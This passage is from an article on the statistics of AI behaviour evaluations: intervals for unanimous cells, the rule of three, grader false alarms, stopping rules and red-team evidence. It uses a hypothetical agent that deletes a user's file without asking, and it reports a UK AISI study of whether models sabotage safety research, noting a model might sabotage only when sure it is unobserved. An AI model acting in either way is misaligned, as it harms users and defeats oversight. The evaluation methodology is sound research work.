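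In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured how firmly eight models hold their views on 78 moral dilemmas. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and for seven of them Wang and Koch read the probability of each digit. The most likely digit had an average probability of about 69% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and nearly 100% for Qwen-3.7-Max. A few answers per dilemma could have shown that these two models differ, but not that Qwen-3.7-Max was so close to 100%.

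The method depends on which probabilities the provider reveals. The interface for the eighth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives none, so Wang and Koch drew 20 answers per dilemma, and their estimates for that model move in steps of 5 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, the providers return only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers gave any missing digit a probability of zero. They checked that this left out less than 1% of the probability on the seven digits. It could leave out more with a longer list of options or a model that spreads its probability more evenly.

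Refusals can also disappear from the result. Wang and Koch rescale the probabilities of the seven digits to add up to 100%. If a model would begin 40% of its replies with "I" (as in "I can't answer that"), the rescaling removes that 40%, just as leaving refusals out of the denominator would. To measure how often the model acts among all its answers, an evaluator has to keep the probability on other opening words and find out how those replies end.

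Reading probabilities helps much less with models that reason before they answer. In the earlier example with an underlying rate of 90%, the evaluator would read a 99.8% probability of deleting in most replies and 0.2% in the rest. To recover the 90%, the evaluator would still need repeated sampling, generating many separate pieces of reasoning and averaging the resulting probabilities.

Even an exact probability applies only to the wording tested. Wang and Koch had GPT-4o rephrase a sample of their dilemmas in two other ways without changing the options or the scale. They could compare Qwen-3.7-Max's answers across all three wordings for 15 of these dilemmas, and its most likely digit stayed the same for only 60% of them.

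## The range of underlying rates that a unanimous cell allows

Evaluators often cannot read a model's option probabilities, so they must infer the underlying rate from the count alone. Five deletions out of five are plausible at an underlying rate of 99% or 80%, but at 10% they would happen in only one of every 100,000 sets of five answers. Evaluators can express the range of plausible rates as a 95% interval. They calculate its lower and upper limits from the count, using a method meant to capture the underlying rate in 95% of repetitions of the evaluation. Several methods do this reasonably well for unanimous cells, but the most widely taught one fails completely for them.

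### Why the usual error bar has no width

The usual error bar starts from the standard error, an estimate of how far an act rate typically falls from the underlying rate by chance. For an act rate *r* based on *n* answers,

standard error = √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of *r*. In the folder cell *r* is 100%, so 1 − *r* is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. One deletion out of one would give the same result.

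The error comes from using *r* in place of the underlying rate. For an agent that deletes 80% of the time, the true standard error with five answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or 18 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't know the 80%, and when all five answers are the same, using *r* gives an estimated standard error of zero. The larger multiplier that textbooks recommend for small samples (2.78 instead of 1.96 for five answers) doesn't widen the interval, because the standard error it multiplies is zero.

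The intervals for mixed cells of five answers are little better. Four deletions out of five give an interval from 45% to 115%, and three give 17% to 103%. The intervals for one and two deletions extend below 0%. So none of the six act rates that five answers can produce has a usable error bar.

Resampling, or the bootstrap, is a common alternative when a formula is in doubt, but it also gives a unanimous cell an error bar of zero. The evaluator draws five answers at random from the five collected, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the act rate of this resample. After thousands of resamples, the spread of the recorded rates serves as the error bar. If all five collected answers are deletions, every resample contains only deletions, so the rates are all the same.

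Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, ran into this problem with models that control a robot arm from camera images and an instruction. They started the robot in 200 scenes with empty, meaningless or impossible instructions and counted how often the arm stayed still. In many conditions it never did. Because every bootstrap draw would have returned 0%, they reported a Wilson interval (explained below) for such results, for example 0% to 1.9%. That upper limit is probably somewhat too low, because the Wilson formula treats all 200 scenes as independent, whereas scenes from the same task tend to turn out alike. The team's bootstrap accounted for that similarity.

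An error bar of zero width always misses the underlying rate unless that rate is exactly 0% or 100%. If the agent's rate is 99%, a cell of five answers is unanimous 95% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 5% of the time. The miss is only one percentage point, but the error bar shows no uncertainty. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, note that for any fixed number of observations, the share of intervals that contain the true rate falls to zero as that rate approaches 0% or 100%.

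They also show that collecting more data improves the usual interval less reliably than most users assume. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. At 592, the interval calculated from a single event ends just below 0.5%, so every sample with exactly one event misses the true rate. Textbooks try to prevent such failures with conditions, such as requiring *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) to both be at least 5. An evaluator can't check this condition because *p* is unknown. A true rate of 50% with 40 observations meets it, yet the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

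### A test on simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the usual methods do at the sizes common in tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve and justifies the 1.96. They drew 100 underlying rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in total. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each method's interval contained the true rate. This share is the method's *coverage*, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

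The usual interval and the bootstrap both contained the true value less often than they should have. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. With three items, coverage must be much lower. If the underlying rates are evenly spread, half of all cells are unanimous, and each unanimous cell gets a zero-width error bar that misses the true rate.

An evaluator who tries to compensate by treating 99% intervals as 95% ones widens the error bars of mixed results, some of which were already wide enough, but leaves those of unanimous results at zero width. Consistent with this, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

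Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes, and the team recommends both. It also tested the Clopper-Pearson exact interval, which never falls short of its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The team argues for using the recommended methods even on large samples, because nobody can say in advance how large a sample must be for the usual method to work, and the recommended methods are as easy to run and no worse on large samples.

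The simulated items represent benchmark questions that a model gets right or wrong, but the same calculation applies to repeated answers to one dilemma. It arguably fits them better, because answers to one prompt in fresh conversations all have the same underlying rate, while benchmark questions differ in difficulty. The team also found the problem in published results on a maths contest with 15 problems and a tool-use test with 20. Some of the error bars they calculated had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

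### Three lower limits for a unanimous cell

Clopper and Pearson published the exact interval in 1934. For a unanimous cell it takes one line of algebra. An underlying rate of *p* produces *n* acts out of *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. The lower limit is the rate at which this probability is just 2.5%, so that anything lower would make the observed result rarer still:

*p*ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

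When all five answers are deletions, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the underlying rate that would produce this result 2.5% of the time, which is 0.025^(1/5), or 48%. The threshold is 2.5% because a 95% interval splits the 5% of misses it allows equally between its two ends. The upper limit is 100%, since an agent that always deletes would produce five deletions.

The Wilson interval goes back to a four-page note, Wilson's *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927). It keeps the 1.96 standard errors of the usual method but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the act rate. The lower limit is the candidate that lies exactly 1.96 of its own standard errors below 100%. Squaring both sides, with 3.84 as the square of 1.96, gives

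(1 − *p*)² = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so *p* = *n*/(*n* + 3.84)

For five answers the limit is 5/8.84, or 57%. At that underlying rate the standard error is 22 points, and 1.96 times 22 is 43, the distance from 57% to 100%.

A Bayesian interval requires a *prior*, which specifies how probable each underlying rate was before the evaluator saw any answers. The simplest is the uniform prior, under which all rates from 0% to 100% are equally probable. The evaluator then weights each rate *p* by *p*ⁿ, the probability of *n* acts in *n* answers at that rate. The resulting probability that the underlying rate lies below *x* is *x*ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is 54% for five answers. This equals the exact limit for six answers, so for a unanimous cell the uniform prior raises the lower limit as much as one more agreeing answer would.

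The table gives the lower limit for a cell with an act rate of 100%.

| Answers, all acting | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 21% | 16% |
| 3 | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

For the folder cell, five deletions out of five are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about half (48%, 54% or 57%, depending on the method) to 100% or very nearly 100%. The agent may delete the file practically every time, or it may ask the user first in almost half of conversations, but a results table that shows "100%" makes the first possibility look established.

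For an act rate of 0%, subtracting each figure in the table from 100% gives the highest underlying rate that the cell allows. If the agent had asked first all five times, its underlying rate of deletion could be as high as 52% by the exact method, 43% by Wilson's or 46% with the uniform prior. After ten such answers the exact upper limit is 31%, and after 100 it is about 4%.

When a cell's single answer is a deletion, the exact method excludes only rates below 2.5%. The largest cells in the table, from Ng and Kasneci's robot experiment, have 100 identical answers each, and each on its own still allows rates as low as 96%.

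The rates inside an interval are not all equally plausible. An agent with a rate of 48%, at the low end of the range, would give five deletions out of five in only about one attempt out of 40.

The *n* in these formulas has to match the denominator of the act rate. In the earlier example of two deletions and three refusals, if an evaluator leaves out the refusals, *n* is 2 and the exact lower limit is 16%, rather than the 48% for five unanimous answers.

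### The rule of three

Medicine has a shortcut for the same problem, which sets the upper limit for an event's rate at 3/*n* if the event has not occurred in *n* cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. They credit the formula to Hanley, who published *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* with Lippman-Hand in 1983.

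The rule follows from the exact method with a threshold of 5% instead of 2.5%. If the underlying rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. If 100 answers contain no deletion, the underlying deletion rate is probably below 3%.

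With only a few answers, the limit isn't small, so the approximation is inaccurate. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule only for *n* above 30. The table compares the rule's limit with the exact limit at the same 5% threshold.

| Answers, none acting | 3/*n* | Exact one-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
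| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |

The rule always overestimates the upper limit, so it never makes a model look safer than the exact limit does. At *n* = 5 it is 15 percentage points too high, and with three answers or fewer it does not exclude any underlying rate. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is quick to calculate, so there is no reason to use the shortcut on small cells.

Its limits are also not comparable with those in the earlier table, because the rule of three is *one-sided*. It allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end and sets no lower limit, while the 95% intervals in the table allow 2.5% at each end. After five answers without a deletion, the exact upper limit is therefore 45% if one-sided and 52% if two-sided. A one-sided limit is legitimate if the evaluator decided before seeing the answers that only one direction mattered, for instance because the aim was to show that the model rarely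 acts. An evaluator who would have reported a unanimous result in either direction should use the two-sided limits.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule is no longer simple once an event has occurred, which makes comparisons awkward, and that combining several of its limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose an evaluator puts ten dilemmas to a model five times each and the model never acts. The rule gives an upper limit of 60% for each dilemma, so the average of those limits is also 60%. But applied to all 50 answers together, the rule limits the average of the ten underlying rates to 6%, even if the rates differ.

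### Where the methods disagree

At *n* = 5, the choice of method decides whether the result excludes a deletion rate of 50%. The Wilson and uniform-prior lower limits lie above 50%, while the exact lower limit lies just below it. An agent that deletes half the time has a 1 in 32 chance, or 3.1%, of deleting five times out of five, which is slightly above the exact method's 2.5% cutoff. An evaluator who wants to claim that the agent deletes more often than not should therefore collect a sixth answer. If that answer is also a deletion, all three methods exclude 50%.

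Statisticians mostly object to the exact interval for being too cautious. Brown and colleagues do not recommend it. For 40 observations or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one with the Jeffreys prior, which makes rates near 0% and 100% more probable than those in the middle. Like Bowyer and colleagues, they object to the exact interval's length, because an interval labeled 95% that contains the true rate 99% of the time is longer than necessary and obscures some of what the data show.

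Five answers can give only six possible results, so coverage is easy to calculate exactly. The table shows how often each 95% interval would contain the underlying rate.

| Underlying rate | Usual interval | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | 40% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| 97% | 14% | 99% | 86% | 86% |
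| 99% | 5% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

The exact interval is too cautious at every underlying rate. But the other two contain the underlying rate much less often than they should when it is 97%, and rates near 0% or 100% are common among language models. The Wilson interval falls short there because of mixed cells. Four deletions out of five give an interval from 38% to 96%, which excludes 97%, and at that underlying rate about 14% of cells contain at least one "ask first". Brown and colleagues describe these drops in coverage near 0% and 100% and offer a modified Wilson interval to correct them. A cell that is unanimous for deletion does not miss 97%, because its Wilson interval extends to 100%.

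The 0% in the last column arises because software usually computes a Bayesian interval as *equal-tailed*, leaving out 2.5% of the probability at each end whatever the data. After five deletions out of five, the interval runs from 54% to 99.6%, so it excludes 100%, the rate that fits the data best. It also excludes 99.9%, as does the interval from any other result of five answers. The interval therefore never contains the true rate of a near-deterministic model, although after five deletions it misses by less than half a percentage point. Leaving out the whole 5% at the lower end fixes this and gives a range from 61% to 100%.

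The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this weakness. They drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so fewer than one in a hundred lay close enough to the ends to matter. This distribution also matches the uniform prior, and Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to have the right coverage on average when the prior matches the distribution of the true rates. The team repeated the test with other sets of rates, such as one clustered around 83%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. With clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small datasets, but the problem faded as the datasets grew. None of those sets resembles a collection of dilemmas in which many rates are above 99% or below 1%.

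The prior also matters most when there are few answers. With five deletions out of five, the lower limit is 62% under the Jeffreys prior and 54% under the uniform prior, and statisticians have defended both priors as ways of assuming very little. An evaluator who expects agents to be cautious might start from the uniform prior and add two imagined answers in which the agent asked before deleting, which changes the range to 35% to 91%. After 100 deletions out of 100, the cautious evaluator's lower limit is 93%, close to the 96% under the uniform prior.

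A Bayesian analysis can also give a single probability instead of a range. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next answer will match *m* identical ones is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces its history, including the ridicule it drew from Venn, Keynes and others. For the folder cell, the rule gives 6/7, or 86%. That is a more sensible forecast than 100% for someone who knows nothing else about the agent, but it is too low for a model already known to repeat itself.

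*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that, because the prior matters, analysts should put what they know into it. Priors meant to assume nothing can give conflicting results when no event has occurred, as the 54% and 62% above illustrate for the mirror case. For dilemmas, the natural source of prior knowledge is how the same model answered other dilemmas. The paper also warns against using a cautious limit as an estimate. Suppose one agent deletes files in none of five answers and another in ten out of 100. The exact upper limits are 52% and 18%. The first is high only because the evaluator asked that agent so few times, but anyone who ranks the agents by these limits will prefer the second, which is known to delete files.

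For a single unanimous cell in a published table, the exact limit is the easiest to defend. It needs no prior, its coverage is never below the stated level, and a reader can check it on a calculator. It is more cautious than Wilson's limit, lower by nine points at *n* = 5 but by only about one point at *n* = 20. Where a study reports intervals for mixed and unanimous cells together, Wilson's method is a reasonable choice for all of them. Standard statistical software calculates both kinds of interval. Either way, the count should appear beside the interval, as in "5/5, exact 95% interval 48% to 100%", so that readers who prefer another method can apply it.

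## Showing that a model can act and showing that it never does

If the folder agent asks first in all five answers, the exact 95% interval for its underlying rate of deletion runs from 0% to 52%. If it deletes once in five, the interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. Both intervals are too wide to show much about how often the agent deletes, but only the first includes zero. A single deletion proves that the agent can delete the file under those conditions, because an agent with an underlying rate of zero would never do so. No number of answers in which the agent asks first can prove that it never deletes, because an agent that deletes once in a million conversations would pass almost any test.

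Rates of exactly zero may be rare, because when software draws tokens at random, even a very unlikely reply will turn up eventually. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, often below 1%, even when the model refuses in most of its replies. The claim that a model never acts may therefore be false for most dilemmas. A more useful claim is that the model acts less often than a stated rate, chosen according to how often the situation will come up. At a rate of 0.1%, a million conversations like the folder one would contain about 1,000 deletions.

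### Checking that the act happened

One answer labelled as an act proves that the underlying rate is above zero only if the label is correct. In large evaluations, a program or a second language model, called the *grader*, usually labels the answers. If the grader mislabels 2% of answers, the chance that it labels all 50 answers correctly for a model that never acted is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one of them is falsely labelled an act.

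Graders can do worse than that. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 model responses for four categories of harm. Of the resulting 5,000 labels, 146 were "harmful". As a grader, GPT-5 gave the same severity label as the people 93.4% of the time. But it flagged 233 harmless cases and missed 76 of the 146 harmful ones, so only 70 of its 303 flags (23%) were right. High accuracy is easy to reach when nearly every case is harmless, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular flag is correct.

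The rarer the act, the more a grader's false alarms distort its measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that when the true rate is low, false alarms cause more of the error than misses do. Suppose a model acts in 0.1% of answers, and a grader catches 90% of the acts but also flags 2% of the non-acts. The measured act rate will be about 2.1%, or about 21 times the true rate. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a similar problem with its automatic quality checks. The company's own account, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags on a test set were genuine.

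With large totals, an evaluator can correct for the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *f* is the share of non-acts that the grader flags and *s* is the share of acts that it catches. The correction is little help in a small cell. With *f* at 2% and *s* at 90%, one flag in 50 answers gives a corrected rate of 0%, and no flags gives −2.3%.

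Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research. The grader flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. In most cases, the model had reasonably justified a choice that wasn't the best one. The institute reported "no instances" of sabotage, and added that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

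*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 flags that looked like false alarms and found that none clearly was. In 22 of them, the grader had caught a real error, though not the one the researchers had planted. The paper used the rule of three to report an upper bound of about 12% on genuine false alarms, rather than claiming that they never occur.

Running the grader several times and requiring its verdicts to agree takes less work than reading the answers. Rohlfs and colleagues did this, and also changed some grader models and loosened the criteria. Of the 88 flags that remained, 43 were genuine. Repetition removes only random errors, though, and some errors are systematic. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human annotators overruled 43 "unsafe" labels in a sample of 500. In all 43 answers, the model had clearly refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. A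 grader that misreads such answers will probably misread them again on the next run.

A faulty script can produce a unanimous cell by itself. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that its program recorded every verdict of "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", because it searched for the shorter word first and found it inside the longer one. The team noticed because the totals were impossible given transcripts they had already read. A script that searches the folder agent's replies for "delete" would make the same mistake with "I will not delete the file", and could turn five refusals into an act rate of 100%.

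Once a person has confirmed that the model acted, the same prompt is worth running again to guard against a one-off fault in the setup and to get a better estimate of the rate. But failing to reproduce the act doesn't refute it, because a model that acts in 2% of its answers has a 36% chance of not acting in any of another 50.

### Stopping at the first act

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can delete the file can stop after the first confirmed deletion. It would be a mistake, though, to report the act rate at that point as an estimate of how often the agent deletes the file. Suppose the agent deletes the file 10% of the time, and the evaluator stops at the first deletion or after five answers, whichever comes first.

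| First deletion | Reported act rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Answer 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Answer 3 | 33% | 8.1% |
| Answer 4 | 25% | 7.3% |
| Answer 5 | 20% | 6.6% |
| None in five | 0% | 59% |

The average reported rate is 20%, twice the true one. Without the limit of five answers it would be 26%. One cell in ten has a rate of 100% even though the agent asks first nine times out of ten, whereas a fixed five answers would produce that rate only once in 100,000 cells. In a study that claims five answers per cell, a rate of 33% or 50% is a sign that someone stopped early or that answers are missing, but a rate of 100% is not.

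Statisticians call sampling until a set number of events *inverse sampling*. According to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), Haldane first discussed it in 1945. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias of the simple rate can be considerable when the set number is small, and one is the smallest possible. If the evaluator instead continues until the second act or a later one, with no upper limit on answers, subtracting one from both counts gives estimates that average out to the underlying rate over many repetitions. Two acts in 21 answers then give 1/20, or 5%.

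Bayesian intervals don't need this correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, relies on the *stopping rule principle*, under which a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and on how probable the observed answers are at each underlying rate. The decision to stop changes neither. The principle covers the full interval calculated from all the answers, but not a "100%" reported in a table without an interval.

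Stopping early can also hide acts. Some evaluation software keeps sampling until an interval is narrow enough, as Ortin (2026) proposes in *SafeLLM4SE*, a method for testing AI systems that write software. Ortin uses the Wilson interval for yes/no outcomes, with a total width of 10 percentage points as an example target. A cell with no acts reaches that width after 35 answers, but a model with an underlying rate of 2% would show no act in 35 answers 49% of the time. To guard against this, Pilditch's software treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate falls below 1%, so it keeps sampling for longer.

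Retrying within a conversation raises a similar problem. In the sabotage tests, the model that played the user could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, often after a refusal. If the tested model has a 10% chance of acting on each of three attempts, it acts on the last attempt 10% of the time but on at least one attempt 27% of the time. Souly and colleagues therefore counted outcomes on the last attempt separately from outcomes on any attempt.

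### How many answers without an act are enough

Five answers without an act are good evidence against a high underlying act rate but almost none against a low one. If the rate is 1%, the probability of no act in five answers is 0.99⁵, or 95%. If the rate is 50%, the probability is 3.1%, so the result favours 1% over 50% by 30 to 1. If the rate is 10%, the probability is 59%, so the result favours 1% over 10% by only 1.6 to 1. It favours a rate of 0% over 1% by only 1.05 to 1.

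To plan a test, the evaluator can pick a rate that would matter and ask how many answers would probably reveal it. Keeping the chance of seeing no act at or below 5% requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is close to 3/*p* for small rates. It is the one-sided upper limit from the previous section solved for *n*.

| Underlying rate | Chance of no act in five answers | Answers needed for a chance of 5% or less |
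|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

If a model acts half the time, an evaluator needs five answers to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it act once or more. If it acts 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299, and each further tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many answers.

These figures assume that the grader catches every act. If it catches only one in five, it will flag just 0.2% of the answers from a model that acts in 1% of them, and the evaluator needs 1,497 answers instead of 299. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a grader for customer-transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and concludes that a 0% rate from such a grader cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. That seems right when nobody has measured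 what share of acts the grader catches. When someone has, the evaluator can adjust the limit, but the measurement often comes from few cases. One of MagicSchool's graders caught 12 out of 12 deliberately severe failures, and Rohlfs and colleagues note that the exact lower limit on the share of such failures it catches is 73.5%.

Refusals also weaken a result of zero acts. Two of the models in the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused the research tasks, and a refusal does not show whether the model would have sabotaged the task. If 100 of 300 answers are refusals and no answer contains an act, the one-sided upper limit on the act rate is 1.0% for all answers but 1.5% for answers in which the model took on the task.

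Measuring rates far below 1% by counting takes too many answers, and extrapolation is one alternative. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of harmful output for each of several hundred queries, in most experiments by reading token probabilities. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning but too rough to certify that something never happens.

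### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result can ever count for. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. It concerns red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and it rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within a fixed testing budget. In the main examples, the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated rate *p*. A clean result on *n* prompts then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

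((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, the table uses Kaur's formulas to show which rate each result favours.

| Rates compared | No harmful output | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | lower rate, 14 to 1 | lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | lower rate, 1.7 to 1 | higher rate, 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
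| 0.01% and 0.005% | lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |

As the harm gets rarer, a clean result becomes weaker evidence, while a single failure comes to favour the higher rate by nearly 2 to 1. The two are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur argues that above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. With five answers, the two are equal at about 14%, so for any rarer act, one deletion in five answers is stronger evidence than none.

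Kaur's leading example of this reversal is less striking than it sounds. The preprint reports that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. But a model with that rate should fail about five times, so both results favour the lower rate, as the first row of the table shows. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure also favours the lower rate once the harm rate exceeds twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

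These comparisons are about how often a model produces harm. Kaur separately considers whether it can do so at all, and there the asymmetry is much stronger. A reproduced failure favours "capable" by a factor of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that isn't real, while a clean result hardly changes the odds. *ε* must cover the whole procedure, not a single answer. If a grader mislabels 2% of answers, the chance of at least one false "act" in 50 answers is 64%. A flag that nobody has checked by reading the answer then favours "capable" by only about 1.6 to 1, rather than the 50 to 1 that the 2% error rate suggests.

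The preprint makes two main assumptions. It treats the trials as approximately independent, which Kaur concedes is doubtful when many prompts are variants of one template. It also takes its harm rates from published estimates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative", instead of measuring them. The mathematics is old, as Kaur notes, and anyone can check it. The sample sizes of 299 and 2,995 follow from the formula above, regardless of the rest of the preprint. Seven of the eight test suites in the preprint have at least 299 prompts, and none has as many as 2,995.

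Kaur's most practical suggestion is a *positive control*, which means running the same test on a model known to show the behaviour. If such a model deletes in 90% of its answers to a given wording and an acceptable model deletes in 10%, a single answer without a deletion favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If nobody has tried the wording on a model known to delete, five answers without a deletion might only mean that the wording never leads any model to delete.

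### What a report has to state

Readers need the counts to do any of these calculations, and developers have often left them out. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents was reported with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish it in full separately. It does not cover the system cards of the past year.

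Kaur's template for reporting a clean red-team result has 22 fields, some of which call for statistical modelling. For act rates on dilemmas, six items are enough to let readers judge a unanimous cell:

| Item | What readers need it for |
|---|---|
| Number of acts | Calculating an interval, together with the number of answers |
| Number of answers | Telling one act out of one from 50 out of 50 |
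| Refusals and invalid answers | Choosing the denominator that fits their question |
| Wordings, with the answers to each | Seeing whether the result comes from one text or several |
| Settings, including model version, temperature and reasoning effort | Repeating the test and comparing it with others |
| Stopping rule | Knowing whether the act rate is biased |

Sampling settings matter even for simple summaries. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Those answers came from several temperatures, so the figure may not hold for a test run at only one. Ortin asks for the number of runs and the sampling procedure beside every interval. If a grader labelled the answers, the report should also give the grader's known error rates and the number of flagged answers that a person read.

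For the folder dilemma, all of this fits in two lines: "0 deletions in 50 answers (47 asked first, 3 refused), one wording, fixed option order, model version as listed, temperature 1, medium effort, 50 answers planned in advance." A reader can then work out that the underlying deletion rate on that wording could still be as high as 7%.

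## Repeated answers to one wording and the dilemma in general

The 7% limit in the last example applies to one wording, with fixed settings, on the day of the test. More answers to the same prompt would narrow the range but provide no evidence about a prompt that describes the thumbnail differently or lists the options in another order. Researchers still tend to present such results as findings about the dilemma in general or the model's values. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, tested two OpenAI models on one trolley prompt and one footbridge prompt. Himmelreich quotes them as finding "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances" between the models, although they acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts. Kaur warns against a similar mistake with harm rates, which depend on the model, the testing procedure and the scoring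 rule, so a change in the procedure can change the rate while the model stays the same.

### One trolley problem in seven wordings

Himmelreich repeated the Pfeffer study in March 2026 with four OpenAI models, collecting 1,000 answers per model for each dilemma. He then tested other wordings with 100 answers per cell. The original trolley prompt included the problem's name but no description of it, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and a request for a Yes or No and the number of deaths. The table gives the share of Yes answers, which endorse killing one person to save five.

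| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Original, "No or Yes" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Situation described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Situation described, "No or Yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Suppose two evaluators had each asked GPT-4o five times, one using the original wording and the other the described situation. The first would have had a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of finding an act rate of 0%, and the second would almost certainly have found 100%. The exact 95% intervals for those two results, 0% to 52% and 48% to 100%, hardly overlap. Both evaluators would be right about their own wording but wrong to report their result as what GPT-4o does in the trolley problem.

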